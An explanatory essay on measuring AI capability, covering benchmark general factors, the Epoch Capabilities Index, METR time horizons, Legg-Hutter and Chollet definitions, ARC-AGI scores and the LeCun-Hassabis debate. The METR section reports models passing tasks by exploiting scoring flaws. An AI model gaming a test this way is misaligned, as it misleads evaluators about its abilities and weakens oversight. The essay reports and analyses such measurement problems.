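### How a general factor can arise without a general ability

New models are usually better than old ones at nearly everything, and this alone can produce a general factor. Here are six imaginary models.

| Model | Released | Arithmetic score | Reading score |
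|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 2023 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 2024 | 50 | 60 |
| D | 2024 | 60 | 50 |
| E | 2025 | 80 | 90 |
| F | 2025 | 90 | 80 |

In each year, the model that is better at arithmetic is worse at reading. Across all six models, however, the two tests correlate at 0.92, and a single component, which mostly reflects how new a model is, accounts for 96% of the variation.

Size has a similar effect among models of the same age. Ilić and Gignac found that the general factor correlated at 0.54 with a model's number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. A company that trains a larger model on more text improves many abilities at once, much as a rich school may have both a better orchestra and a better football team than a poor one, even though playing music doesn't help the footballers.

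Shared training data is another possible cause. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. A model that has learned from more of this text does better on questions about both law and medicine, even if learning law doesn't help with medicine. Thomson explained human test scores in the same way, with mental elements in place of pieces of text. Developers also train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, which can raise several scores together.

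The factor is useful for prediction whatever its cause. If a new model is trained in a similar way, its scores on ten benchmarks predict its score on an eleventh well. But the factor is weak evidence that a model has one underlying capacity, or that improving the model at one task would improve it at the rest. The studies also include only general-purpose language models, and adding chess programs and translation software would lower the correlations considerably.

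### Krakauer's rise and fall of the general factor

Krakauer tried to separate the general factor from the effect of time. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, although more than half of the possible scores were missing. For the 19 models with results on all of five main benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variation. When he subtracted from each score the value expected for the model's release date, that share fell to 77%, so time explained only part of the general factor.

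He also divided the models into periods and analysed each one separately, using four benchmarks.

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| Since September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with the first reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that models had begun to specialise, with some better at long chains of reasoning and others at recalling facts. If so, a single number would describe newer models less well than older ones.

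The figure of 64% can't support this conclusion, because it comes from only four models. The average correlation between tests in that period was 0.43, but with so few models the true value could be anywhere from about −0.9 to 0.98. Even if the models had scored at random, the largest component would have accounted for roughly 60% of the variation on average. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small for a statistical test.

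The middle two periods give a better comparison. On five benchmarks, with seven models in each period, the general factor's share fell from 92% to 77%. Krakauer regards this as a real change in how companies built their models. It may be, but seven models per period is a small sample, and the tests had also become easier for the models, whose average score rose from 59% to 80%. When every model answers nearly every question on an arithmetic test correctly, the remaining differences are mostly luck and correlate little with scores on other tests. The general factor's share can then fall even if no model has specialised.

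After removing the general factor, Krakauer found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. He took them as a sign that models gain some abilities at the expense of others, but negative correlations are almost inevitable here. The five benchmarks contribute about equally to the first component, so once it is removed, each model's five remainders add up to nearly zero. A high remainder on one test must be offset by low ones on others, which produces an average correlation of about −0.25 whatever the models are like. The positive exceptions are more informative. Advanced mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming. However, none of his analyses confirmed a second factor, so one main dimension remains the best description of these data.

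### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A plain average of benchmark scores is a poor way to compare GPT-4 with a model from 2026, because the two have mostly been tested on different benchmarks and all the leading models now score close to 100% on tests that were hard for GPT-4. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining 41 benchmarks into a single scale, using models tested on several benchmarks to link them. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Google DeepMind funded the paper and helped write it, but the index belongs to Epoch.

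Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score one should expect from a model on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. Apart from the slope, the formula is the Rasch model, so an AI model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

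For example, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. Multiplying 4.6 by each slope gives 0.37 and 0.97, which the formula converts to expected scores of 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

| ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
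|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 160 | 76% | 96% |

Calculating the index means running the formula backwards, from scores to capabilities. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, so that a score of 88% means a model is 20 points above the benchmark's difficulty. An old model scores 50% on the old benchmark. A newer one scores 88% on the old benchmark and 50% on the new one. The latest model has been tested only on the new benchmark, where it scores 88%. The latest model is then 40 points above the old one, although the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

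In practice the scores don't fit together exactly, so Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once and publishes a 90% range for each model. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, because scores near the top or bottom give little information about its capability. Epoch AI has less data on small models because it gives priority to testing leading ones, according to its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. One small model from 2023 has an ECI of 54, with a range of 33 to 72.

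The best models' ranges are narrower but still overlap. Claude Fable 5 has an ECI of 162.5, Claude Opus 5 has 161.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol has 161.1, each with a margin of about three points. These scores are too close to show which of the three is the most capable.

### Whether "15 points a year" means anything

The ECI has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 126 and Fable 5 scores 162. This doesn't mean Fable 5 is 29% more capable than GPT-4, because the ratio depends on the two scores Epoch chose. If Epoch had given the same two reference models 0 and 100, GPT-4 would score −19.

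Epoch AI once estimated progress at about 15 points a year. In its more recent figures, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Epoch AI calls such rates meaningless in themselves because they depend on the two scores chosen to set the scale. If those scores were 0 and 1 instead of 130 and 150, the same progress would be 0.7 points a year.

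However, the number is meaningful to readers who know the scale. Fourteen points is 70% of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A gain of that size would also raise a model's score from 50% to 95% on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, or from 50% to 75% on one with WeirdML's.

It is less clear whether all points are the same size. In theory, Epoch AI writes, going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. This depends on the formula, and another formula would fit the scores equally well. Suppose we replace each capability C with A = e^(C/10), and each difficulty D with B = e^(D/10). The expected score becomes

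A^(10α) / (A^(10α) + B^(10α))

Both scales give the same prediction for every model and benchmark, so no test result could favour one over the other. But AI's steady gain of 14 points a year on the first scale becomes a fourfold increase in capability each year on the second.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that capability rises in a roughly straight line over time, even though the calculation doesn't use release dates. This regularity is real and makes the ECI convenient for spotting changes, but it doesn't show that intelligence itself grows by equal amounts, just as the second formula doesn't show that intelligence quadruples.

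Epoch AI treats a change in the rate as a sign that progress has sped up or slowed down. This is reasonable for a sudden change, because a sharp bend in the line remains a bend on any smoothly stretched scale. A gradual curve is less informative, since a different formula could straighten it. Even a sharp bend could come partly from the choice of benchmarks. Many new tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time as reasoning models, which do best on these tasks. If Epoch had added tests of drawing or spatial judgement instead, the acceleration after 2024 might look smaller.

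The single number also hides specialisation. Epoch AI calculates separate scores for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, and a model can score 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score on the general Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) despite being excellent in its own field. A company could therefore build a dangerous hacking system that gets a low score on the ECI.

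### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizon uses a unit that everyone understands, the minute.

1. METR gives software tasks to skilled people and records how long they take.
2. It has an AI model attempt the same tasks and records which attempts succeed.
3. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed.
4. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%.

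If a task takes a person *t* minutes and the model's horizon is *h* minutes, the curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^α)

where α again determines how steep the curve is. Suppose that α is 1 and the horizon is 60 minutes. The model then has an 80% chance at a task that takes a person 15 minutes, a 50% chance at one that takes an hour, and a 20% chance at one that takes four hours. Its 80% time horizon is therefore only 15 minutes. The minutes are always a person's, and the model may finish much sooner.

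METR's curve is the same type as Epoch's, with the logarithm of human working time in place of a benchmark's difficulty. METR measures difficulty separately by timing people, while Epoch has to infer it from the models' scores.

### What a true zero does not prove

Time is measured on a ratio scale, which has a true zero, so a two-hour horizon is twice as long as a one-hour horizon. That doesn't necessarily mean the model with the longer horizon is twice as capable, because capability may not be on a ratio scale. The length of the mercury column in a thermometer also has a true zero, but a day when the column is twice as long isn't twice as hot.

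The table compares METR's figures with Epoch AI's. METR published the first four horizons in January 2026 and later corrected recent values downward by up to 20%.

| Model | Released | ECI | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.8 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 320 minutes |
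| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | About 12 hours |

Measured in minutes, AI progressed more than twice as much in the six months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 as in its entire previous history. But those six months brought fewer than two doublings, compared with almost six from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The ECI shows a similar pattern to the doublings, rising 24 points before GPT-5 and 5 points after it. Someone who wants to know how much human working time AI could replace may prefer minutes, but there is no obvious reason to prefer minutes to doublings when measuring how much more intelligent the models have become.

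The exponential curve of the time horizon and the straight line of the ECI therefore describe much the same progress. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 ECI points roughly matched one doubling of the time horizon when the index came out. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. In January METR estimated a shorter doubling time, 89 days, for the period since 2024, but a longer one, 196 days, for the whole period since 2019. In April the AI Futures Project put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months.

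The two scales agree less well about individual models. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 have the same ECI, but in METR's January figures Opus 4.5's horizon was about 50% longer than GPT-5's. METR tests mostly software work, while the ECI covers a wider range of subjects, so a model especially good at programming will do better on METR's scale.

A model's horizon also depends on whom METR times. If METR had hired people who worked at half the speed, every task would have taken twice as long and every model's horizon would have doubled, but the doubling time would have stayed the same. METR's trend is therefore more trustworthy than any single horizon, and a horizon of "12 hours" doesn't necessarily mean a day and a half of an employee's work.

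Human time also isn't a good measure of difficulty for every kind of work. In the Remote Labor Index, longer projects were no harder for agents than shorter ones. Even in research and software, Naam's figures for real work at OpenAI and Google give far shorter horizons than benchmarks do.

### The ceiling METR reached in 2026

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A model this capable succeeds at most of the longest tasks available, so the task length at which it would succeed half the time lies beyond the data, and any estimate of it depends on how one extends the curve.

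Suppose METR's longest tasks take people 16 hours, a model succeeds at seven out of ten of them, and α is still 1. Extending the curve gives a horizon of 37 hours. If the model succeeds at one more, the horizon jumps to 64 hours. METR could add longer tasks, but it would have to pay skilled people to spend a week or more on each one, and by the time they finished, the models would have improved again.

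Cheating makes the problem worse, because models sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in how it is scored. In June 2026, METR gave three values for GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon, depending on how it treated cheating, and didn't consider them robust. In the same imaginary example, suppose the model solves six of the ten tasks honestly, cheats on two and fails the other two. Its horizon is 64 hours if cheating counts as success, 48 hours if METR leaves those two tasks out, and 24 hours if cheating counts as failure. Counting the two tasks as successes rather than failures therefore more than doubles the horizon, a difference equal to several months of progress at the recent pace.

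Counting a cheating attempt as a failure seems natural, because the model hasn't shown that it can do the work. But this could understate the model's ability, since it might have solved the task honestly if the loophole hadn't been there, and finding the loophole may itself have taken skill. People who fear losing control of AI have reason to worry about a model that finds loopholes its testers missed, whatever its time horizon.

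Neither scale has a mark for human intelligence. The ECI compares AI models only with one another. METR bases each task's length on how long it takes people, but a skilled person with enough time can finish tasks far longer than 16 hours, so there is no obvious task length at which people would succeed 50% of the time. Epoch could calculate an ECI for people by giving them its benchmarks, but the result would depend heavily on how many questions were about law and medicine, which recent models know better than most people do, and how many were about things like visual puzzles.

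## Mathematical definitions of machine intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed, roughly, to avoid choosing benchmarks by including every possible test. They collected informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and reduced them to a single definition of intelligence, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula for measuring the intelligence of any machine, animal or person.

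### The Legg-Hutter measure

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number that reflects how well the agent is doing. A game of chess is one environment, with a reward for winning. The agent's intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far.
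- μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a ten-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024.

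There are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter can't weight them all equally. They favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. If a test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, a sensible person answers 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Knowledge may also be more useful to an agent in its actual surroundings than a preference for simplicity. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, would drive terribly compared with a system that already knows something about roads.

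The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low. One that remembers which actions led to rewards scores higher, because most environments have some regularity it can use. One that also plans ahead scores higher still. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for one about 16 times as large. Only the agent that plans ahead climbs on purpose. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, can only play chess, so it scores below the agent that learns but doesn't plan.

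Psychologists never found a ratio scale for intelligence, and this score isn't one either. It lies between 0 and 1, but zero doesn't mean an absence of ability. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) notes that getting the lowest possible score is as hard as getting the highest, because an agent has to understand its environments to avoid every reward. A highly capable agent that tried to minimize its reward would score worse than one that acted at random.

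### How a change of computer reverses the ranking

Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. Agent A scores 0.9 in the maze and 0.3 in the card game, while agent B scores 0.5 and 0.8. To combine these scores, we need the length of the shortest program for each environment. That length depends on the computer that runs the program, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. On one reference machine, the maze takes two bits and the card game takes four. Another has a built-in command for dealing cards, so the card game takes only two bits, while the maze takes four.

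| Reference machine | Weight of maze | Weight of card game | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/4 | 1/16 | 0.244 | 0.175 |
| Second | 1/16 | 1/4 | 0.131 | 0.231 |

For example, agent A's score on the first machine is 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.3 × 1/16. A counts as more intelligent when the first machine is used and B when the second is used, although neither agent has changed.

The choice of universal computer can matter much more in the Legg-Hutter measure than it does for many other purposes. Any universal computer can imitate any other with a translation program, so switching computers lengthens the shortest programs by at most the length of the translator. An extra 100 bits makes little difference to a file that takes a million bits to describe, but it divides an environment's weight in the Legg-Hutter measure by 2^100, or about 10^30.

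Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of reference machine could change the ranking, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter showed that the effect could be large. They describe an environment where the agent's first action is to press one of two buttons. One leads to heaven, where the agent gets the maximum reward forever, and the other to hell, where it never gets any. On a suitable reference machine, this environment has 99.9% of the weight, so every agent that presses the heaven button scores above 0.999 and every other agent scores below 0.001, whatever else they can do. Leike and Hutter also prove that any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, gets arbitrarily close to the top score on some machine, while AIXI gets close to zero on some machine.

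Nobody has found a good definition of a "natural" machine, which we would need to exclude these machines as rigged. Markus Müller tried to identify the machines that others can imitate most easily, but his calculation had no solution. Requiring a short translator to and from some standard machine doesn't help either, because somebody has to choose the standard.

Across all computable environments, every ranking of agents depends on the weights. If the maze and the card game were the only environments, an agent that earned 0.95 in both would beat A and B on either machine. But Leike and Hutter prove that no agent can do at least as well as another in every environment and better in some, because for any agent there is an environment that rewards its particular choices and punishes different ones. Using an ordinary programming language as the reference machine might well give a reasonable ranking,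 but Epoch AI also got one by choosing 41 benchmarks.

### A definition that no computer can apply

No computer can calculate the measure exactly, even with a fixed reference machine. Finding the shortest program for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever finish.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern, so in practice people run statistical checks. If mathematicians had defined randomness as passing those checks, someone could have designed a sequence with a pattern that passed them.

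A practical test could similarly try an agent in a large sample of randomly generated environments. It could also replace K with a computable measure that counts a program's running time as well as its length. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test uses such a measure to rate puzzles like those in IQ tests. One puzzle is to find the missing letter in a, a, z, c, y, e, x, _ . The answer is g, because the sequence alternates between a, z, y, x and a, c, e, g. The C-Test gives this puzzle a complexity of 12, compared with 9 for continuing a, d, g, j. People have taken the test with plausible results, but it only measures how well they spot patterns, whereas the Legg-Hutter measure also covers acting on them. Approximations make the Legg-Hutter measure usable, but somebody still has to choose the language to write the environments in.

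### Why there may be a free lunch after all

Another objection is that general intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter report that some critics infer this from the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to these theorems, any two methods of searching for the best solution do equally well on average over all possible problems, if every problem counts equally.

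A prediction game works the same way. There are 16 possible sequences of four symbols in which each symbol is 0 or 1. An agent sees the first three symbols and predicts the fourth. After 1, 1, 1, a sensible agent predicts another 1 and a perverse agent predicts 0. Of the two sequences that begin this way, one ends in 1 and the other in 0, so each agent is right once. The same is true of every other beginning, so both agents, like any other strategy, are right in eight of the 16 sequences.

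This result depends on counting every sequence equally, which amounts to assuming that the past is no guide to the future. If patterns continue 80% of the time instead, the sensible agent is right on 80% of the patterns it sees and the perverse one on 20%. Our world is highly structured, since objects keep their shape and physical laws don't change overnight. The theorems therefore don't show that general intelligence is impossible here. If they did, they would also show that children can't learn anything. Legg and Hutter make a similar point about their measure, which doesn't weight environments equally.

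The theorems do show that an agent can't learn from experience without making some assumptions about its world. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet concludes that intelligence should be measured over a stated range of tasks, and disagrees with Legg and Hutter's search for one absolute scale. He considers even human intelligence specialised, a view he has also used to argue against an intelligence explosion.

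### Chollet's definition

Legg and Hutter say they would count a machine as intelligent if it did well in a wide range of environments, even if it worked by looking up a good response to every situation in an enormous table. Chollet would credit that machine with almost no intelligence, because it has only skill. With unlimited practice data, a programmer could give a program the same kind of skill at any video game by storing good moves and having the program look up the most similar situation.

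Chollet uses OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, as an example of skill gained through data. It had the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice and beat top players, but it could play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. Leaving out the technical details, the contribution of each task is

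value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over the chosen range of tasks. Value is how much the person doing the measuring cares about the task. Prior knowledge is how much of the solution the system contains before it starts learning. Experience is the relevant information it receives that is still new to it. Generalisation difficulty is how much of the solution the system can't get from its starting knowledge or from whatever worked in training.

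Here are three imaginary learners that all reach a skill of 1 on a task with a value of 1.

| Learner | Generalisation difficulty | Prior knowledge | Experience | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the task in 10 lessons | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.00 |
| Needs 100 of the same lessons | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.12 |
| Engineers built in most of the solution | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

An ordinary benchmark would give all three the same score. The second learner's experience exceeds 1 because information it failed to absorb the first time counts again.

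Chollet also measures information by the length of the shortest program, so his definition is no easier to compute than Legg and Hutter's and also depends on a reference machine. The choice of machine matters less in his definition because he divides one length by another instead of using a length as an exponent. If a solution takes a million bits, 100 more barely change the ratio. But the values and the range of tasks are openly subjective. Chollet recommends tasks that matter to people, so a higher score means more efficient learning of things people care about.

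Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people mean by the word. An elderly mathematician may learn new software slowly and still solve problems that none of her students can. Many people would call her intelligent for this, but Chollet would call it skill and treat it as evidence of how well she once learned.

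### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Calculating how much prior knowledge a language model has after training on much of the internet would be hopeless. Chollet instead designed puzzles for which such knowledge should be of little use. In the original Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. In one puzzle, a red shape moves towards a blue one until they touch. The test-taker must work out the rule and draw the result for a new grid, getting every square right. The puzzles use no words and require only ideas that Chollet thinks people are born with, such as objects, small numbers, simple geometry and the pursuit of goals. There were 1,000 puzzles, all different, and he kept 200 private so that developers couldn't prepare for them. He reported that a typical person could solve most of the evaluation puzzles without practice.

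AI systems eventually did well on the original ARC-AGI puzzles by using large amounts of computing power, so ARC-AGI-2 made the puzzles harder for them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private set. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the grids with interactive games. People can solve all of the games, which require players to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error.

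| Test | System | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 98% |
| ARC-AGI-2, private set | Best competition entry | 2025 | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, standard software | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, software with OpenAI's features | September 2026 | 99.9% |

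The ARC-AGI-3 scores come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests. The ARC-AGI-1 score is in Zvi's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, which gives the cost as 52 cents per puzzle.

### One model, two scores on the same day

The ARC Prize Foundation published both of GPT-6 Astra's scores on 3 September, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The scores differ because each used a different harness, the software that shows the model the state of the game and carries out its moves. The standard harness is the same for every company's models. The other, called the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for managing context, the material available to a model as it works. Whether the model still has its notes on what each button does makes a big difference in a long game.

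OpenAI's model scored 62.7% without OpenAI's features, more than twice Claude Opus 5's score in July. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026), is true only of the last 37 points. The Foundation uses the standard figure to compare models, which is sensible because a company could otherwise overtake a rival by writing better software around a worse model. A customer deciding whether to buy the product would care more about the higher figure.

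Chollet's definition can be applied to the model alone or to the model plus its harness, but in the second case whatever engineers built into the harness counts as prior knowledge. General-purpose note-taking would add little, because it contains no information about the games. A harness designed around these particular games would add a lot, because the engineers would have done some of the learning themselves. The two scores alone don't show how much prior knowledge OpenAI's features contain.

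The same problem affects the rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in less than six months. The models may have become much better at learning unfamiliar games. Their developers may also have trained them on thousands of similar games, which would be another way of gaining skill through data. Chollet wanted a test that nobody could practise for, but it is hard to stop a company that knows the format from creating practice material. The results therefore don't refute his definition, which divides a system's successes by what it needed to achieve them, because the score counts only the successes.

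A model's running cost does not fill this gap either. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy on ARC puzzles could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency, and it presents its analysis of cost and performance as support for Chollet. But his formula is written in terms of information, and he lists efficient computation as a separate property that could be added. A model could be cheap to run even though it needed an enormous amount of training, or expensive to run even though it learns quickly.

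*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that the puzzles may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) compared models' scores on the first two ARC tests with their scores on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer, and found that models with better ARC scores didn't reliably have better LMArena scores. People may vote for a friendly tone, so this comparison isn't conclusive. But Chollet himself wrote that a good intelligence test should come with evidence that it predicts success on real-world tasks. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% casts doubt on whether the puzzles meet that requirement, since the same model completed only 20.8% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, while the ARC Prize Foundation says that it isn't claiming Astra is AGI.

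### Recent proposals

Dhar and colleagues propose measuring generality instead of intelligence. They sort tasks by difficulty and plot a curve of how often a model succeeds at each level. A model that fails only the hardest tasks can have the same average as one that fails only trivial tasks, so Dhar and colleagues argue that the shape of the curve matters too. They define generality as 1 divided by the spread of the model's successes across difficulty levels.

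This formula can give a much better model a lower score. A model that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder gets a generality of about 3.5, while one that solves every task up to difficulty 4 gets about 0.4, because its successes are spread over a wider range of difficulties. The formula therefore can't rank models by itself, though it is reasonable to ask whether a model that solves hard problems also fails easy ones. Dhar and colleagues also define generality more simply, as average performance over a range of tasks. Someone then has to decide how common each task is in that range, which is the same problem as with the maze and the card game.

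Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six existing definitions and prefers those based on prediction. A system can predict well without doing anything useful with its predictions, as when a weather model forecasts rain but doesn't act on the forecast. Chen therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict accurately and to benefit from the predictions. This fits many cases, from animals hunting to companies planning, but "benefit" depends on the system's goal. A chess program that deliberately loses to a child benefits from its predictions if its goal is to please the child, but not if its goal is to win.

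Rudolf Carnap, the philosopher whose method Chen uses, gives a reason to doubt Chen's hope that the long debate about how intelligent AI is can finally end. Carnap thought that a scientific definition of an everyday word is more or less useful, rather than right or wrong. When he applied this to "probability", he decided that people used the word for two things: how strongly evidence supports a claim, and how often something happens in the long run. He thought no broader concept covered both. "Intelligence" may have the same problem. Legg and Hutter define it by how well an agent does, and Chollet defines it by how efficiently an agent learns. A machine with an enormous table of answers could be very intelligent by Legg and Hutter's definition and hardly intelligent at all by Chollet's.

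## Whether human intelligence is general enough to be the yardstick

Most definitions of AGI use people as the standard, whether workers or a well-educated adult. In December 2025 two leading AI researchers, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, argued publicly about whether human intelligence is general enough to be that standard. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist, because human intelligence is highly specialised. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence.

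### The two arguments

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, gives the fullest version of his argument.

1. A brain has limited memory, time and attention, so it can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible functions (rules that turn an input into an output).
2. Evolution shaped human brains for the part of that range that mattered for survival, such as moving around and understanding what we see.
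3. People can't perceive their own blind spots, so their abilities seem general to them.
4. Human intelligence is therefore specialised.

The first step is true. A grid of 10 by 10 black or white squares can show about 10^30 different pictures. Most rules for sorting these pictures into two piles have no pattern, so learning one means memorising the answer for every picture, which is far more than any brain or computer could store. But this means that neither people nor machines can be general across all possible functions, so it doesn't show that people are more specialised than the AI systems we compare them with.

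The second step needs evidence about people in particular, and LeCun's main example is chess. He thinks people are bad at it because they can't remember enough positions to search through the possible moves. Goldfeder and colleagues add that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best player ever, is good only by human standards, because it isn't particularly hard to write a program that beats him. Walking, which people find easy, is much harder for computers.

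Hassabis accepts that any practical system has to specialise to some extent. His argument is about what a brain could do without practical limits.

1. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute anything computable if it has enough time and memory.
2. Brains are approximately Turing machines, and so are AI foundation models such as large language models.
3. With enough time, memory and data, a brain could therefore learn anything computable.
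4. This is what makes it general. Universal intelligence, by contrast, would mean acting intelligently in every computable environment.

He also draws the opposite lesson from chess, which he sees as evidence that human intelligence is general. People invented chess, modern science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

### Able in principle, able in practice

A person with a pencil could follow a chess program's instructions by hand and play as well as the program. If the program examines ten million positions before each move, and she needs ten minutes for each position, her first move will take 190 years. She can play superhuman chess in principle, but too slowly for it to be useful. With unlimited extra memory, a home computer from the 1980s would also be general in this sense. Following a program is also easier than discovering one, so Hassabis's third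 step requires more than the first two provide.

Hassabis apparently judges AI by a different standard. He says foundation models are approximately Turing machines too, but Fortune (2026) reports that he gives AGI only a 50% chance of arriving within the decade, and that one of the gaps he sees is learning from a few examples. That gap concerns efficiency, which is a matter of degree, unlike being a Turing machine.

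Much of the dispute is therefore about the meaning of "general". Both men accept that finite systems have to specialise and that computers play better chess than people. LeCun reserves "general" for something that no finite system could be, while Hassabis uses it for something that even a very slow system could be. Dhar and colleagues avoid both extremes by defining generality as average performance over a stated range of tasks. A robot could then be general across handball, badminton and polo without anyone having to decide whether it has general athletic ability. By this definition, people are very general across school subjects and trades but hardly general across the rules for sorting grids.

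Another question, a factual one, is how well people can learn things that evolution didn't prepare them for. According to Columbia Engineering, LeCun said in an earlier talk that the only problems people can imagine are the ones they can imagine. This is true, but people can imagine many problems that they can't solve. Biologists could describe the problem of predicting a protein's shape long before anyone could solve it well, and AI researchers then built AlphaFold to do it. Asking whether AlphaFold counts as a human ability is much like asking whether a harness counts as part of a language model.

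Goldfeder and colleagues also mention echolocation, which many animals do far better than people. Some blind people have learned to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes, though much less precisely than a bat. People can learn skills far removed from those evolution selected for, but they are often mediocre at them.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to stop aiming for AGI. They think a good definition of the goal has to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and they reject seven entries in a list of existing definitions. OpenAI's wording appears twice, once as inconsistent, because economically valuable tasks are only a subset of all tasks, and once as impossible to assess, because the list of tasks keeps growing. The first complaint is mostly about the name, since a definition can be useful even if "general"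 is an exaggeration. They reply that the name misleads researchers into copying people, when AI could also do valuable things that people can't.

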